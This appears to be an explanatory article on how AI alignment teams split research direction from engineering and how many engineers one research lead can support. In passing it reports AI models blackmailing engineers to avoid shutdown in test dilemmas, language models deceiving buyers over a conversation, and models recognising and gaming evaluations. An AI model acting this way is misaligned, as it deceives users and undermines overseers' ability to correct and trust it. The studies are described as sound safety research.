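# Hiring research engineers to expand the capacity of AI alignment teams

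## What alignment teams do and why senior researchers' time limits their growth

Hiring research engineers is one proposed way for AI alignment teams to do more research while they are short of experienced people to lead it. These teams study how to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. They work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), nonprofits, startups and universities.

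A July job advertisement, Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), gives an idea of the range of work alignment teams do. The company's alignment team looks for sources of bad behavior in its Gemini models and tries to remove them. It simulates risks it expects from later systems, studies what goes on inside models, and builds controls meant to hold even if an AI agent working inside the company has the wrong goals. It also advises executives. Much of this work consists of experiments in which someone changes a model, or the situation around it, and measures what happens.

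Experiments require two kinds of work. *Research direction* means choosing the question, designing the test, judging what the results mean and deciding what to do next. *Research engineering* means building the software, data and infrastructure for experiments, running them and making them reliable. A research lead sets direction for other people and is responsible for the result. A research engineer mainly does the engineering, whatever their job title.

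### One project in six stages

The two kinds of work are easiest to see in a single project. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a change in training could make a language model less deceptive.

The team first had to choose a research question, which is part of the work called research direction. Developers already trained chat models to be safe, but earlier studies had found that deception persisted after that training, and most existing measures scored one statement at a time. A salesman can mislead a customer over ten minutes without telling an outright lie. So the team asked how far a model moves its listener's beliefs from the truth over a whole conversation, and whether training can reduce that distance.

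Designing the test is direction too. In the team's main scene, one language model plays the seller of a house and has to persuade a buyer to come to a viewing. The seller knows five facts: the house is small, it has a garage and a basement, it has no backyard, and the neighborhood is noisy. A second model plays the buyer, with no hint that the seller might lie. Another model reads the conversation and estimates what the buyer now believes. The measure, which the team named belief misalignment, is

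(distance from the truth at the end − distance from the truth at the start) ÷ number of seller's turns

where the distance adds up the buyer's error on all five facts. Suppose the buyer starts undecided, at 0.5 on each fact, for a total distance of 2.5. The seller calls the house spacious, and the buyer's belief that it is big climbs to 0.9. The true value is 0, so the total distance is now 2.9. If the seller spoke twice, the score is 0.2. (The team rescaled its published scores to run from 0 to 1.)

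An older measure counted any change in the buyer's beliefs, so a seller who truthfully mentioned the garage could look deceptive. To choose among five measures, the team had 20 people rate 60 dialogues. Belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.74 for the older measure and 0.58 for the weakest. Its lead over the second-best measure is small for a sample of 60 dialogues.

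A good measure also needs the right comparison. The LessWrong post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained a model on true answers in one version and false answers in another, then tested it on unrelated material, including questions about Chinese state censorship. The training changed the model by the same amount in both versions. A researcher who ran only the false version could have concluded that dishonesty spreads from one subject to another.

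Somebody then has to build the experiment, which is research engineering. Abdulhai and colleagues extended OpenRLHF, a free software package for training language models on feedback, to handle multi-turn conversations, get scores from a judging model and track the buyer's beliefs. They then generated dialogues covering different combinations of what the buyer believed and wanted and what the seller lied about. This gave them about 9,700 examples for training and 2,400 held back for testing.

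Running the experiment is also engineering work. The team trained a fairly small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in seven ways. Reinforcement learning produced the version with the lowest deception score. In this method, the model holds a conversation, receives a score that gets worse as the buyer's beliefs move further from the truth, and adjusts to score better next time. A bug anywhere in that loop can still produce plausible results, which is one reason the job definition should include reliability.

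| Model | Success at the selling task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model before training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Developer's own chat version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Interpreting such results is also part of directing research, and it takes more than finding the lowest number. Abdulhai and colleagues opened their paper with the fall in deception from 0.49 to 0.11, a 77.6% reduction, and judged that it came "without significant sacrifice to task performance". But success at the task fell by about a quarter. Some of that drop may be unavoidable when an honest model has to describe a small house on a loud street. Imitation training halved the deception without lowering the task score, and the table doesn't settle which of the two models a lab should prefer. The team also trained and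 tested the model on the same scene with the same measure, so the model may have learned to score well on that measure more than to be honest.

Measuring only how often a model deceives can also mislead a team. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates how often a model lies from how successful its lies are. Training for honesty reduced how often the model lied. Training on a different reward, which graded deception, had no clear effect on how often it lied but could make its lies more successful, a change that a team tracking only frequency would have missed.

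The last of the direction stages is deciding what to do next. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes such a decision at Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, the company's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The team's obvious first step was to train on scenarios much like the test dilemmas. About 10,000 examples of the model behaving well reduced the rate of bad behavior from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of those examples reduced it to about 1%.

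The test score had fallen so low that the problem appeared nearly gone. But separate automated audits showed no matching improvement, and training on cases similar to the test had made the test less useful for detecting problems. So the team switched to quite different data, conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. Training on this data matched the earlier improvement with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. A capable engineer told to lower the test score could have kept lowering it, but recognizing that the score was no longer very informative took a different skill.

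People in the field use the term research taste for that skill, which includes picking promising questions, scoping them well and abandoning failing ones early. In *My research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda writes that setting priorities well requires research taste and that it takes a long time to develop. He also treats priorities as something to revisit at every stage of a project, which makes direction and engineering harder to separate than the six stages suggest. The person running an experiment makes small choices about it all day and is often the first to notice that a result looks odd.

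Career guides divide research roles in slightly different ways. In *AI safety researcher career review*, researchers direct the program while engineers build the systems and do the analysis, so engineers also do some of the interpretation. *AI safety technical research career review* distinguishes research leads, who propose projects, manage a team and set direction, from contributors, who carry out the research.

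### How language models made engineers necessary

Before large language models, alignment research needed little software because it consisted largely of predictions about what might go wrong with systems nobody had built yet. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. This gave researchers something to experiment on. Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, explained what this meant for hiring in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021).

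Jones reasoned that some problems expected in powerful future systems may already exist in weaker ones, so solving them now could help to solve them later. In his view, this meant running experiments on real models, which need a lot of custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on anything that size. He wrote that a shortage of excellent engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that several other safety organizations felt the same.

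He suggested that readers test themselves by asking whether, with a few weeks' work, they could add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. Six days later, Jones (2021), in *[Job] AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, told a mailing list for women in machine learning that "all our research reduces to" contributions of this kind.

That was a recruiting pitch, and it overstates the case. The house-seller project needed real engineering, but its team made a lot of progress by extending a free package, and more code would not have helped them interpret the drop in task success. Jones's broader point, that the pace of experiments depends on engineering, has held up better. In *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, Hughes and Perez report that "getting ideas to work quickly" makes up 70% of how Ethan Perez judges whether someone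 is a strong collaborator. Kutasov and colleagues count trying many variants of a dataset among the most important parts of their work. They were able to change their approach partly because they could find out quickly that the first one was poor.

However, Jones wrote that Anthropic made no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, so he was not arguing for a division of labor. Labs still differ on this.

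### The shortage of mentors

By late 2025, the complaint had shifted from a shortage of engineers to a shortage of mentors. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that places newcomers with established researchers, carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of that year. Their organizations included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies, and the interviews focused mostly on technical work. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote up the findings, which he described as "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study".

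The MATS interviews are decent evidence that a problem is common but weak evidence of its size. MATS chose the organizations based on its own understanding of the field, and the write-up includes few counts of how many people held a given view. MATS also has a stake in the subject, because the organizations it interviewed might hire its fellows.

They describe organizations that have plenty of talented junior applicants, and sometimes the money to hire them, but not enough senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before quality suffers. This may be because newcomers need help throughout the six stages, such as in deciding whether a question is worth asking, whether the comparison is the right one, whether 0.11 means honesty or a fooled scorer, and whether to carry on. Only somebody who knows the project well can answer these questions, and each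 new junior brings more of them while the lead's time stays fixed.

Because organizations can't spare the time to train people, they are extremely selective and look for candidates who need hardly any supervision. These are usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute immediately. A bad hire would also take up senior researchers' limited time, so employers rely on recommendations from people they trust. According to MATS Research, having worked with a candidate directly, or hearing from a respected colleague who has, counts for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little because professors tend to praise all their students.

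Some interviewees found that even a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or performed well only under close supervision. This worsens the shortage of mentors, because mentors start out as juniors and organizations feel unable to take juniors on.

Some teams at larger, well-established organizations could have supervised more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring. A different mix of staff would not help those teams until someone approved the positions.

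### The proposal and its three claims

In the same interviews, technical organizations expressed a strong preference for people who can quickly run experiments on an agenda that somebody else has set. If that is the work in demand, the people who do it may not need to be apprentice researchers. The proposal is to hire strong software engineers to build and run the experiments, while research leads still choose the question and the test, interpret the results and decide what to do next. It depends on three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

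*Engineers are easier to find than research leads.* *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, says that strong software engineers could apply right away for jobs contributing to experiments, even without a background in machine learning. One route it gives to becoming a research lead includes a doctorate from a top-ten program. But in 2021, Anthropic could not find enough engineers. Some engineering jobs are also hard to fill from outside. MATS Research found that frontier labs rely heavily on engineers they already employ for implementation work, which means putting a known safety technique into a production model without damaging its other functions.

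An engineer with ten years in industry should not need a research lead to teach them how to write dependable software, but they may need quite a lot of help with experimental design, such as seeing why an experiment needs a second version with the labels reversed. Even an engineer who does superb work under close supervision takes up senior researchers' time, which is what teams are short of.

Whether another engineer raises a team's output depends on where its projects get stuck, as does the number of engineers one lead can support. Another engineer would have brought the house-seller team's results sooner if the team spent most of its time extending the training software. If it spent that time debating whether belief misalignment really captures deception, another engineer would have added to the results that the same people had to interpret.

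## How laboratories divide engineering from research direction

Organizations that do alignment research divide the six stages of a project in four main ways. Some hire scientists and engineers for separate jobs. Others have a single role and expect everyone in it to do both kinds of work. Frontier labs often separate the people who develop safety techniques from those who build them into production models. Evaluation bodies, which test models that other organizations have trained, tend to specify the division between research direction and engineering in their job descriptions.

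One company can use several of these arrangements at once. Most public evidence about them comes from job advertisements, which describe the work as employers want applicants to see it and rarely mention all six stages. Some entries in this comparison are therefore inferences from the duties listed.

| Stage | Separate jobs | One shared role | Research apart from implementation | Evaluation bodies |
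|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Anyone who can persuade a manager | Leads set the area; the individual frames a hypothesis | Research team | Scientist, within a lead's program |
| Designing the test | Project leader, usually a scientist | The individual | Researchers test the idea; implementers test for side effects | Scientist |
| Building the experiment | Mostly engineers | The individual | Researchers build a trial version; implementers build the production version | Engineer |
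| Running it | Scientists and engineers | The individual | Each group runs its own tests | Engineer |
| Interpreting the result | Project leader | The individual | Researchers judge whether it works; implementers judge what it costs | Scientist |
| Deciding what to do next | Project leader and manager | The individual, within the team's priorities | Whoever answers for the production model | Scientist, within a lead's program |

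### Separate jobs for scientists and engineers

In May 2022 DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) advertised three kinds of technical job on its two alignment teams. It expected research scientists to have the most research experience and publications, software engineers to be the best at designing and maintaining large programs with other people, and research engineers to fall somewhere in between.

DeepMind normally required a doctorate for scientists but not for engineers. It was willing to accept scientists with equivalent research skill, but warned that it did not expect to meet such candidates in practice. As a rough test for research engineers, it suggested reproducing a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Software engineers needed no machine learning experience, but they did need experience with high-performance code and large shared codebases.

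Reproducing a paper is a sensible test for a research engineer because someone else has already chosen the question and designed the experiment. The candidate has to build and run it, then work out why the results differ from the paper's. Explaining the difference takes some interpretation, but much less than deciding whether the experiment was worth doing.

The interviews also covered more than technical skill. DeepMind told applicants they might have to discuss whether an AI assistant that learned about its own training would try to manipulate that training. The interviewers had no correct answer in mind and wanted to see how applicants approached a confusing, badly specified question.

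Of the two teams, only the Scalable Alignment team wanted software engineers. It ran a few large projects on the company's strongest models. The Alignment team, which hired only scientists and research engineers, ran many small projects, often on smaller models that were less of an engineering challenge. How finely a lab divides the work probably depends in part on how big its experiments are.

Anyone on DeepMind's Alignment team, whatever their job title, could start a project by convincing a manager that it was worth doing and persuading enough colleagues to join. Each proposal had to explain how the project would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. DeepMind called the boundaries between the jobs "blurry" and wrote that research engineers "can and do propose and lead projects if capable". It cited a recent paper with a research engineer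 as last author, a position that usually goes to the senior person who guided the work.

Google DeepMind still had separate jobs for research engineers and research scientists in February 2025, when it advertised for its AGI Safety and Alignment team. It planned to hire mostly engineers in the first batch and a more even mix later in the year. It encouraged strong software engineers with some machine learning background to apply as research engineers, and it again offered to consider scientists without doctorates, this time without the warning.

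Rohin Shah, who wrote the advertisement and helps lead the team, thought a lot of simple or obvious work would make AI significantly safer, provided that somebody foresaw the need for it and did it well. He called such projects "roofshots", as opposed to moonshots. This strategy helps explain the team's preference for engineers, because a team that pursues roofshots can use more of them than a team waiting for a breakthrough, although foreseeing which work will matter is still part of setting research direction. The team's small engineering group, which maintained infrastructure for its researchers, was also hiring.

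Dividing research and engineering into separate jobs works badly when engineers join only after the prototype is built. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, Andy Jones of Anthropic described a familiar kind of organization where researchers make the enjoyable prototypes and "toss them over the wall" for engineers to clean up. He argued that with large models even the prototype needs serious engineering, so a researcher who can't do that engineering may never produce a prototype to hand over.

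Jones also saw a problem for recruitment. Engineers who expect to spend their days cleaning up apply for research posts instead, where they do poorly because interviewers judge them on their weaker skills. If he is right, a lab that reserves the interesting decisions for scientists will lose some of the engineers it is trying to hire. DeepMind may have had this in mind when it told applicants that engineers could lead projects.

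### One role for both kinds of work

In 2021 Jones presented Anthropic, which had no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, as an alternative to separating the two roles. He thought the boundary was dissolving at every industrial lab he knew. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors, for example, were engineers. At Anthropic, some of the "most pure engineers" had spent weeks studying learning curves, which plot a model's progress during training, and trying different model designs, while one of the purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the software that lets programs on different machines call each other.

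Jones could still tell the pure engineers from the pure researchers. His anecdotes describe what people were free to work on and don't establish whether everyone was equally good at engineering and research. He also overgeneralized about other labs, since DeepMind advertised its three separate jobs six months later.

Anthropic now advertises a job that combines engineering and research, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026). The company asks for significant software or research engineering experience, some experience contributing to AI experiments and some familiarity with safety research. Having written papers is a bonus. Sample projects include writing scripts that produce test questions and training models to subvert the company's own safety techniques. Staff also contribute ideas and writing to research papers.

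In April 2024, Anthropic used the title *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*. It later added "Scientist" to the title but kept almost the same opening description, including the line "You could describe yourself as both a scientist and an engineer."

OpenAI has also moved toward combining engineering and research roles. In 2020, *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3*, written by the leader of a team working on GPT-3, invited separate applications from engineers and researchers. By June 2026, OpenAI had a single opening, *Researcher, Alignment Science*, for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist" who designs experiments, trains models, builds research infrastructure and helps put successful methods into the models OpenAI releases.

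A second OpenAI opening, *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* (2026), comes close to assigning a whole project to one person. The team studies whether a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, stays readable enough for a monitor to catch bad behavior. OpenAI wants someone who can start from an ambiguous question about a model, formulate a hypothesis, build and run an evaluation, analyze the result and "decide what the evidence supports".

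OpenAI's description of the role covers nearly everything after the choice of an ambiguous question, but it does not specify who chooses that question or who decides whether the team should keep working on it. Anthropic partly answers this for its own staff, who work as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts". In March 2026, Anthropic asked candidates on its application form which teams or projects interested them most, and warned that it would not take an application further if none of those teams were hiring. A new employee therefore has a lot of freedom within a project but joins an existing research agenda.

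Google DeepMind adopted similar language in 2026. Its safety team now thinks of the job as "member of technical staff", with some people having more of an engineering "flavour" and others more of a scientific one. Applicants send a CV and a short note, then take a brief screening interview. Those who do well have about four longer interviews, followed by meetings to match them with a team. Candidates may use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, in the engineering interviews.

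The company's July 2026 advertisement for the same team still used the title "Research Engineer". Google DeepMind wants every researcher to be a fairly skilled engineer, so a researcher who can't engineer will struggle to get in. It also has some roles that depend more on engineering, which an engineer can get without research experience.

A shared role is harder to fill because fewer people can do both kinds of work. OpenAI wants its alignment scientists to work independently and not to need "close day-to-day handholding". For another safety job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* (2026), it welcomes "strong executors" with no background in safety, but it also wants them to own ambiguous projects from beginning to end. These requirements protect senior researchers' time by excluding people who would need much of it. That is reasonable for one employer, but it does little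 for the many engineers who could do good work on a question someone else had framed.

Tasks can also go unassigned when nobody's job is defined narrowly. In *Research Program Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI seeks someone to help with important safety priorities "that don't otherwise have an owner". OpenAI attributes the need to a fast-moving team with changing priorities, and such a team would probably leave some tasks unassigned however it divided the work. But if a lab has a designated infrastructure engineer, its staff at least know whom to ask when the infrastructure breaks.

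### Research apart from implementation

A researcher can show that a safety technique works without making it usable in a product, and MATS Research found that frontier labs treat the two tasks as separate jobs. Research staff explore and test new ideas. Implementation staff have to make a technique usable while preserving the model's other abilities, such as following instructions, writing code and getting facts right.

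Implementation staff would have to deal with trade-offs like the one in the house-seller experiment, where the training that made the model least deceptive also made it worse at selling. A researcher can publish both scores and let readers choose, but an engineer implementing the technique in a real product would need to find a version that weakens performance less, persuade somebody to accept the loss, or give up on the technique.

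Implementation has its own questions, tests and judgments. An engineer has to decide which side effects to look for and how much damage is tolerable, so researchers do not set all the direction under this arrangement. The two groups work on different problems, and both need people who can judge results.

Labs also hire differently for engineering and research roles. According to MATS Research, implementation work takes senior software engineering skills that people usually develop over years in industry, and nobody can study implementation work outside a frontier lab. Engineers whom labs recruit internally already know the company's systems and standards, which puts fellows from outside programs at a disadvantage. Labs may still consider fellows for research roles if they have specific expertise, for example in evaluating language models, or strong commitment to the mission.

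This limits how far outside recruitment can relieve a shortage of implementers. A lab can transfer an engineer from one of its own product teams, but it then loses that person's product work. A nonprofit can't train people on a production model it has no access to. The engineers easiest to find on the open market are therefore better suited to building experiments than to this part of safety work.

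Not every team makes the split. OpenAI's alignment scientists work on "both sides", publishing research and integrating promising techniques into released models. Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning* describes a similar combination, in which the hire leads "the development and implementation" of training techniques. Google DeepMind's safety team expects to spend a growing share of its effort on putting its own research into practice. The split that MATS Research found may therefore be common at frontier labs but not universal. Alignment staff may also build a first working version that product engineers later rework.

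When engineers work separately from the researchers who set direction, knowledge can get lost between them. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, an engineer who received only the early training data and the low test score would have had good reason to think the problem was solved.

Teams that do more implementation also seem to give their staff less freedom to choose projects. In 2025 Google DeepMind generally let its safety staff choose their own projects, but it assigned tasks somewhat more often in Frontier Safety, the part of the team that develops and carries out the company's safety framework. In 2026 it wrote that it had less flexibility to adapt the team around new hires because it had taken on more ongoing responsibilities.

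### Evaluation bodies and nonprofits

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the British government, tests frontier models and their safeguards. Its division of work between scientists and engineers, as it describes it, follows the six stages more closely than any lab's description does. According to its September 2026 *Misuse Red Team* advertisement, research scientists typically choose the questions, design the experiments and own the conclusions. Research engineers typically build the systems and code, and are responsible for reliability, speed and reproducibility. The institute adds that staff can combine the two roles or alternate between them.

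The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement (2026) gives the requirements for each job on a team that studies whether tests of AI systems remain trustworthy when models can recognize and game them.

| | Research scientist | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Research code for machine learning experiments | Production-quality code and systems that support research |
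| Models | Hands-on research with language models | Work with language models at scale |
| Judgment | Research taste, and skill at finding flaws in safety claims | An understanding of what research scientists need |
| Writing | Concise, well-motivated research proposals | No separate requirement |

Both roles require a record of good work and the ability to supervise AI agents and check what they produce. As at Google DeepMind, the scientist has to write code, while the engineer does not have to show research taste. The last item on the engineer's side of the judgment row makes the engineer's job a service to the scientists. The institute still expects most hires of either kind to start at the same level, on £85,000 to £95,000, and it lists one selection process for both, with a technical assessment and a research interview.

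Scientists at the AI Security Institute choose questions within a program shaped by a more senior workstream lead. The institute hires these leads to provide "scientific, strategic and managerial leadership", according to its *Workstream Lead* advertisement.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help and what risks that creates, has changed its job titles more than its division of labor. In April 2025 it had separate openings for researchers, research engineers and software engineers. In 2026 it merged its applications for research engineers, research scientists and leaders of research streams into a single application for "Member of Technical Staff" (METR, 2026).

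METR was hiring members of technical staff mainly for one stream, which improves its existing evaluations and runs them on the latest models. That work depends on research execution and software engineering "as opposed to research science". METR also had a separate post for a cloud infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of relevant experience. Pay for both jobs starts at $285,548 a year and goes up to $503,116 for members of technical staff and $428,581 for the infrastructure engineer.

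METR's hiring process can include a coding test, take-home tasks, interviews and a trial of about two days in its office, according to METR's *Careers* page. The trial gives METR some direct experience of working with a candidate, and employers told MATS Research that they trust this kind of evidence most.

Repeated evaluations suit engineering hires because someone has already chosen the question and designed the test, and each new model creates more engineering work without requiring a new research idea. This division of work fails when the test stops measuring what its designers intended. If a model recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, a careful engineer can reproduce the same misleading score every time. Someone has to read what the model did and suspect that the score is wrong, and the engineer who runs the test will often be the first person able to do so.

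### What a shared title changes

Anthropic still distinguishes engineers from researchers when people apply. Its July 2025 careers page, *Join the team making AI safe*, said that large models had dissolved the boundary between engineering and research, and that all technical hires had the title "Member of Technical Staff". The page also described candidates' experience as "strongly bimodal", meaning that most fell into one of two distinct groups, and Anthropic had designed its interviews around that. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world* still advised people with engineering backgrounds to apply as engineers because they would perform better in the interviews.

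A lab could sensibly assess people on their strengths at the interview and then treat everyone alike. Anthropic promises that engineers will have as much input into its direction as anyone else. It points out that all its papers have engineers as authors, often first authors.

Author order is weak evidence for that promise, because first place on a machine learning paper usually goes to whoever did the most work, and an engineer can do most of the work on a question somebody else chose. This also applies to the two engineers listed first on the GPT-3 paper. The DeepMind paper that lists a research engineer last is better evidence of an engineer directing research, but it is a single paper that the company picked as an example. A record of who proposed each project and who could have stopped it would be far more informative than author order.

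Shah's account of Google DeepMind in 2025 is the most direct public description of how an alignment team chooses its projects. Team members could work on what they liked if they found enough collaborators and convinced him that the project could plausibly make AI safer. He guessed that his views determined roughly half of the team's priorities, through formal authority, persuasion and other people deferring to him. He called the figure "completely made up", but he had little reason to exaggerate his influence, because the account was a job advertisement that offered applicants freedom.

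Scientists and engineers on that team had different titles, but both had to convince Shah, and a shared title would not have changed that. A shared title might have encouraged more engineers to propose projects, which could help some of them become research leads, but it would also have given Shah more proposals to assess. Engineers who join existing projects bring him fewer proposals, though someone still has to interpret the additional experiments they run.

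## How many engineers one research lead can support

A research lead's span is the number of engineers the lead can support without work stalling or quality falling. It depends mainly on how often engineers need the lead's help and how long each answer takes. A short calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these quantities interact, but a real team would have to measure its own.

### The span formula

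Suppose a lead has T hours a week for mentoring. Each engineer meets d decisions a week that could affect the experiment, such as whether to drop a batch of odd examples or whether a strange score is a bug. The engineer can't settle a share q of those decisions, and each one that goes to the lead takes h hours. One engineer then costs the lead d × q × h hours a week, so

span = T / (d × q × h)

Suppose a research lead has 20 hours a week to answer engineers' questions, and each engineer faces ten decisions a week, 40% of which need an hour with the lead. Each engineer takes four hours of the lead's time a week, so the lead can support five engineers. If engineers could settle more decisions themselves and only 20% needed the lead, the lead could support ten.

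These figures are upper limits because they assume that questions arrive evenly. In practice, three engineers may get stuck on the same morning. In the simplest standard queue model, where questions arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is h × u / (1 − u), where h is the average time needed to answer a question and u is the share of the lead's mentoring time in use. With four engineers, u is 0.8 and the average wait is four mentoring hours, or about a day if the lead spreads the 20 hours over a working week. With five engineers, u is 1 and the backlog keeps growing. A lead who wants to avoid stalled work therefore needs to support fewer engineers than the upper limit.

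Under this formula, hiring faster engineers lets a lead get the same output from fewer people, but doesn't increase the total output the lead can support. An engineer who works twice as fast meets twice as many decisions, which halves the span. The lead can still answer only 20 questions a week, and at q = 0.4 those answers support 50 decisions' worth of work, regardless of who does it. To get more output per lead, a team has to reduce q or h, or free up more of the lead's time.

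Some labs have tried to find that time by taking other duties away from the lead. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that managers were its most important hires and that it expected management capacity to limit its growth. Anthropic has also advertised for team managers to work alongside technical leads, arguing that one person can't sustainably lead a larger team in engineering, research, project management and people management at once. If handing over project and people management gave a lead five more hours a week for research questions, the lead in the first example could support a little over six engineers instead of five.

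### What makes engineers need less help

Clear specifications reduce q. In the house-seller project, an engineer told only to "measure deception" would have to ask the lead several questions that the written formula for belief misalignment makes unnecessary. Writing such a formula also takes the lead's time, but it can still increase the span. If a lead spends four of the 20 hours on specifications and q falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the span rises from five engineers to 16 / 2, or eight.

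Mature methods help for a similar reason. When METR runs an existing evaluation on a new model, someone has already encountered most of the problems and recorded how to handle them. An engineer who understands an experiment's purpose can also settle questions that the specification missed. For example, an engineer who knows that the house-seller score is supposed to separate deception from ordinary persuasion can tell on their own that a high score for an honest seller is a sign of trouble.

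New methods, vague questions and surprising results raise q, so it will change during a project and is probably highest near the start and when the results come in. A lead with five engineers on one experiment may have idle weeks followed by a week in which everyone needs an answer. Staggering several projects would even out the lead's workload, but the lead would then have to remember the details of each one, which increases h.

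Here q means the share of decisions an engineer *should* bring to the lead, including those they don't. Counting the questions engineers ask can underestimate q, because an engineer may need help without knowing it, as with the misleading test score in Anthropic's blackmail experiments. If an engineer never asked anything, the count would put q at zero and the formula would give an infinite span. A lead can estimate q only by sometimes checking decisions that nobody brought to them, which also takes up the lead's time.

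### Garicano's model of who solves which problem

The idea behind the span formula comes from *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), by the economist Luis Garicano. In his model, production takes time and knowledge. Workers meet problems, some common and some rare, and produce something only if they or somebody else can solve them. Learning to solve more kinds of problems costs more. A worker who can't solve a problem may ask a colleague, who loses some time on the question even if they don't know the answer.

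Teaching every worker to solve every problem would be wasteful, since most would rarely use what they had learned about rare problems. Garicano showed that the efficient arrangement is a hierarchy. Production workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest up to specialists, who do no production and learn to solve rarer ones. The specialists may pass the hardest problems to a still smaller group above them.

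The specialist's time limits how many workers one specialist can support. If each worker meets one problem per period and passes a share q of them to the specialist, who spends a fraction h of the period on each, then n workers take up n × q × h of the specialist's period. Setting that equal to 1 gives n = 1 / (q × h). The span formula is the same equation written in hours and weekly decisions.

In Garicano's version, q is partly a choice. An organization can teach its workers more, and should do so when learning gets easier, which reduces questions and widens the span. When asking gets easier, workers have less reason to learn and pass more questions up. If a lead halves h by answering in a chat channel, the span may therefore not double, because engineers begin to ask things they would once have worked out themselves.

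Later work extended the model to workers of unequal skill. *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) found that less skilled workers learn relatively less in such a hierarchy than they would working alone, which is somewhat relevant to whether engineers go on to become leads. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a later review by the same two economists, reported that early empirical studies had confirmed many of the theory's main implications. They had helped build the theory they were reviewing, and the studies concern firms in general.

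Garicano's model fits research less well than it fits a factory or a law firm. Workers in the model know when they need help, while an engineer with a plausible but wrong result may not. The model's specialists can also solve the problems in their range, but a research lead often gets a question that nobody can answer yet and has to design another experiment with the engineer.

### The cost of taking on new hires

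New engineers need more help than established ones, partly because they don't yet know the code or the purpose of the work. Suppose a lead has 20 hours a week to support engineers, and each new hire takes 10 of those hours for the first 12 weeks and four after that. Two hires who start together use all 20 hours, so any engineers already on the team get no support from the lead for 12 weeks.

A lead who won't cut the help existing engineers get has to hire more slowly and can get stuck well below the full span. Suppose a lead with no engineers hires two. After 12 weeks they need eight hours between them, which leaves 12, enough for one more hire. After 24 weeks the three engineers need 12 hours, which leaves eight, but a fourth hire would need 10. The lead could support five engineers but can't get beyond three without cutting someone's help or finding extra hours for a few months. With q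 at 0.2, the same lead gets stuck at six engineers instead of ten, and takes more than a year to get there.

The average time a lead spends supporting an engineer also depends on how long the engineer stays. Each hire takes 120 hours of the lead's time in the first 12 weeks and four hours a week after that. The average is about 4.7 hours a week over two years and 6.8 over six months. Someone on a three-month placement would leave at about the point when they started to need only four hours a week.

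Organizations do worry about this. Some told MATS Research that growing too quickly could overwhelm the capacity they already had.

### Brooks's argument about late projects

The best-known argument about the extra work new hires create comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and do their parts without talking to each other, as in picking cotton. Software needs two kinds of communication, training and coordination. Somebody has to train each newcomer, and this work grows in proportion to the number of people. If everyone's part has to fit with everyone else's, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs who need to coordinate. A team of three has 3 pairs, a team of five has 10, and a team of ten has 45.

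His worked example starts with a job of 12 person-months, which a manager gives to three people for four months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. Nine person-months of work remain, with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. An experienced programmer spends a month training them, so those three do none of the remaining work that month. The other two complete two person-months, leaving seven. Five trained people can't finish that in the one month left, so they miss the deadline.

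On those figures alone, the additions would help a little. Five people would finish seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, or 4.4 months after the start, whereas the original three would have taken five months. Brooks was more pessimistic because he also counted the work lost in redividing the job five ways and the longer testing, though he quantified neither. He admitted that he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later".

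Researchers have since looked for related effects in records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2022) used what they believed to be the largest curated collection of projects for studying the question, and found that developers in larger teams each produced less. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four different tools and found a negative relationship each time. However, *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) cites a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which output grew faster than team size, though this effect started to weaken above 10 members.

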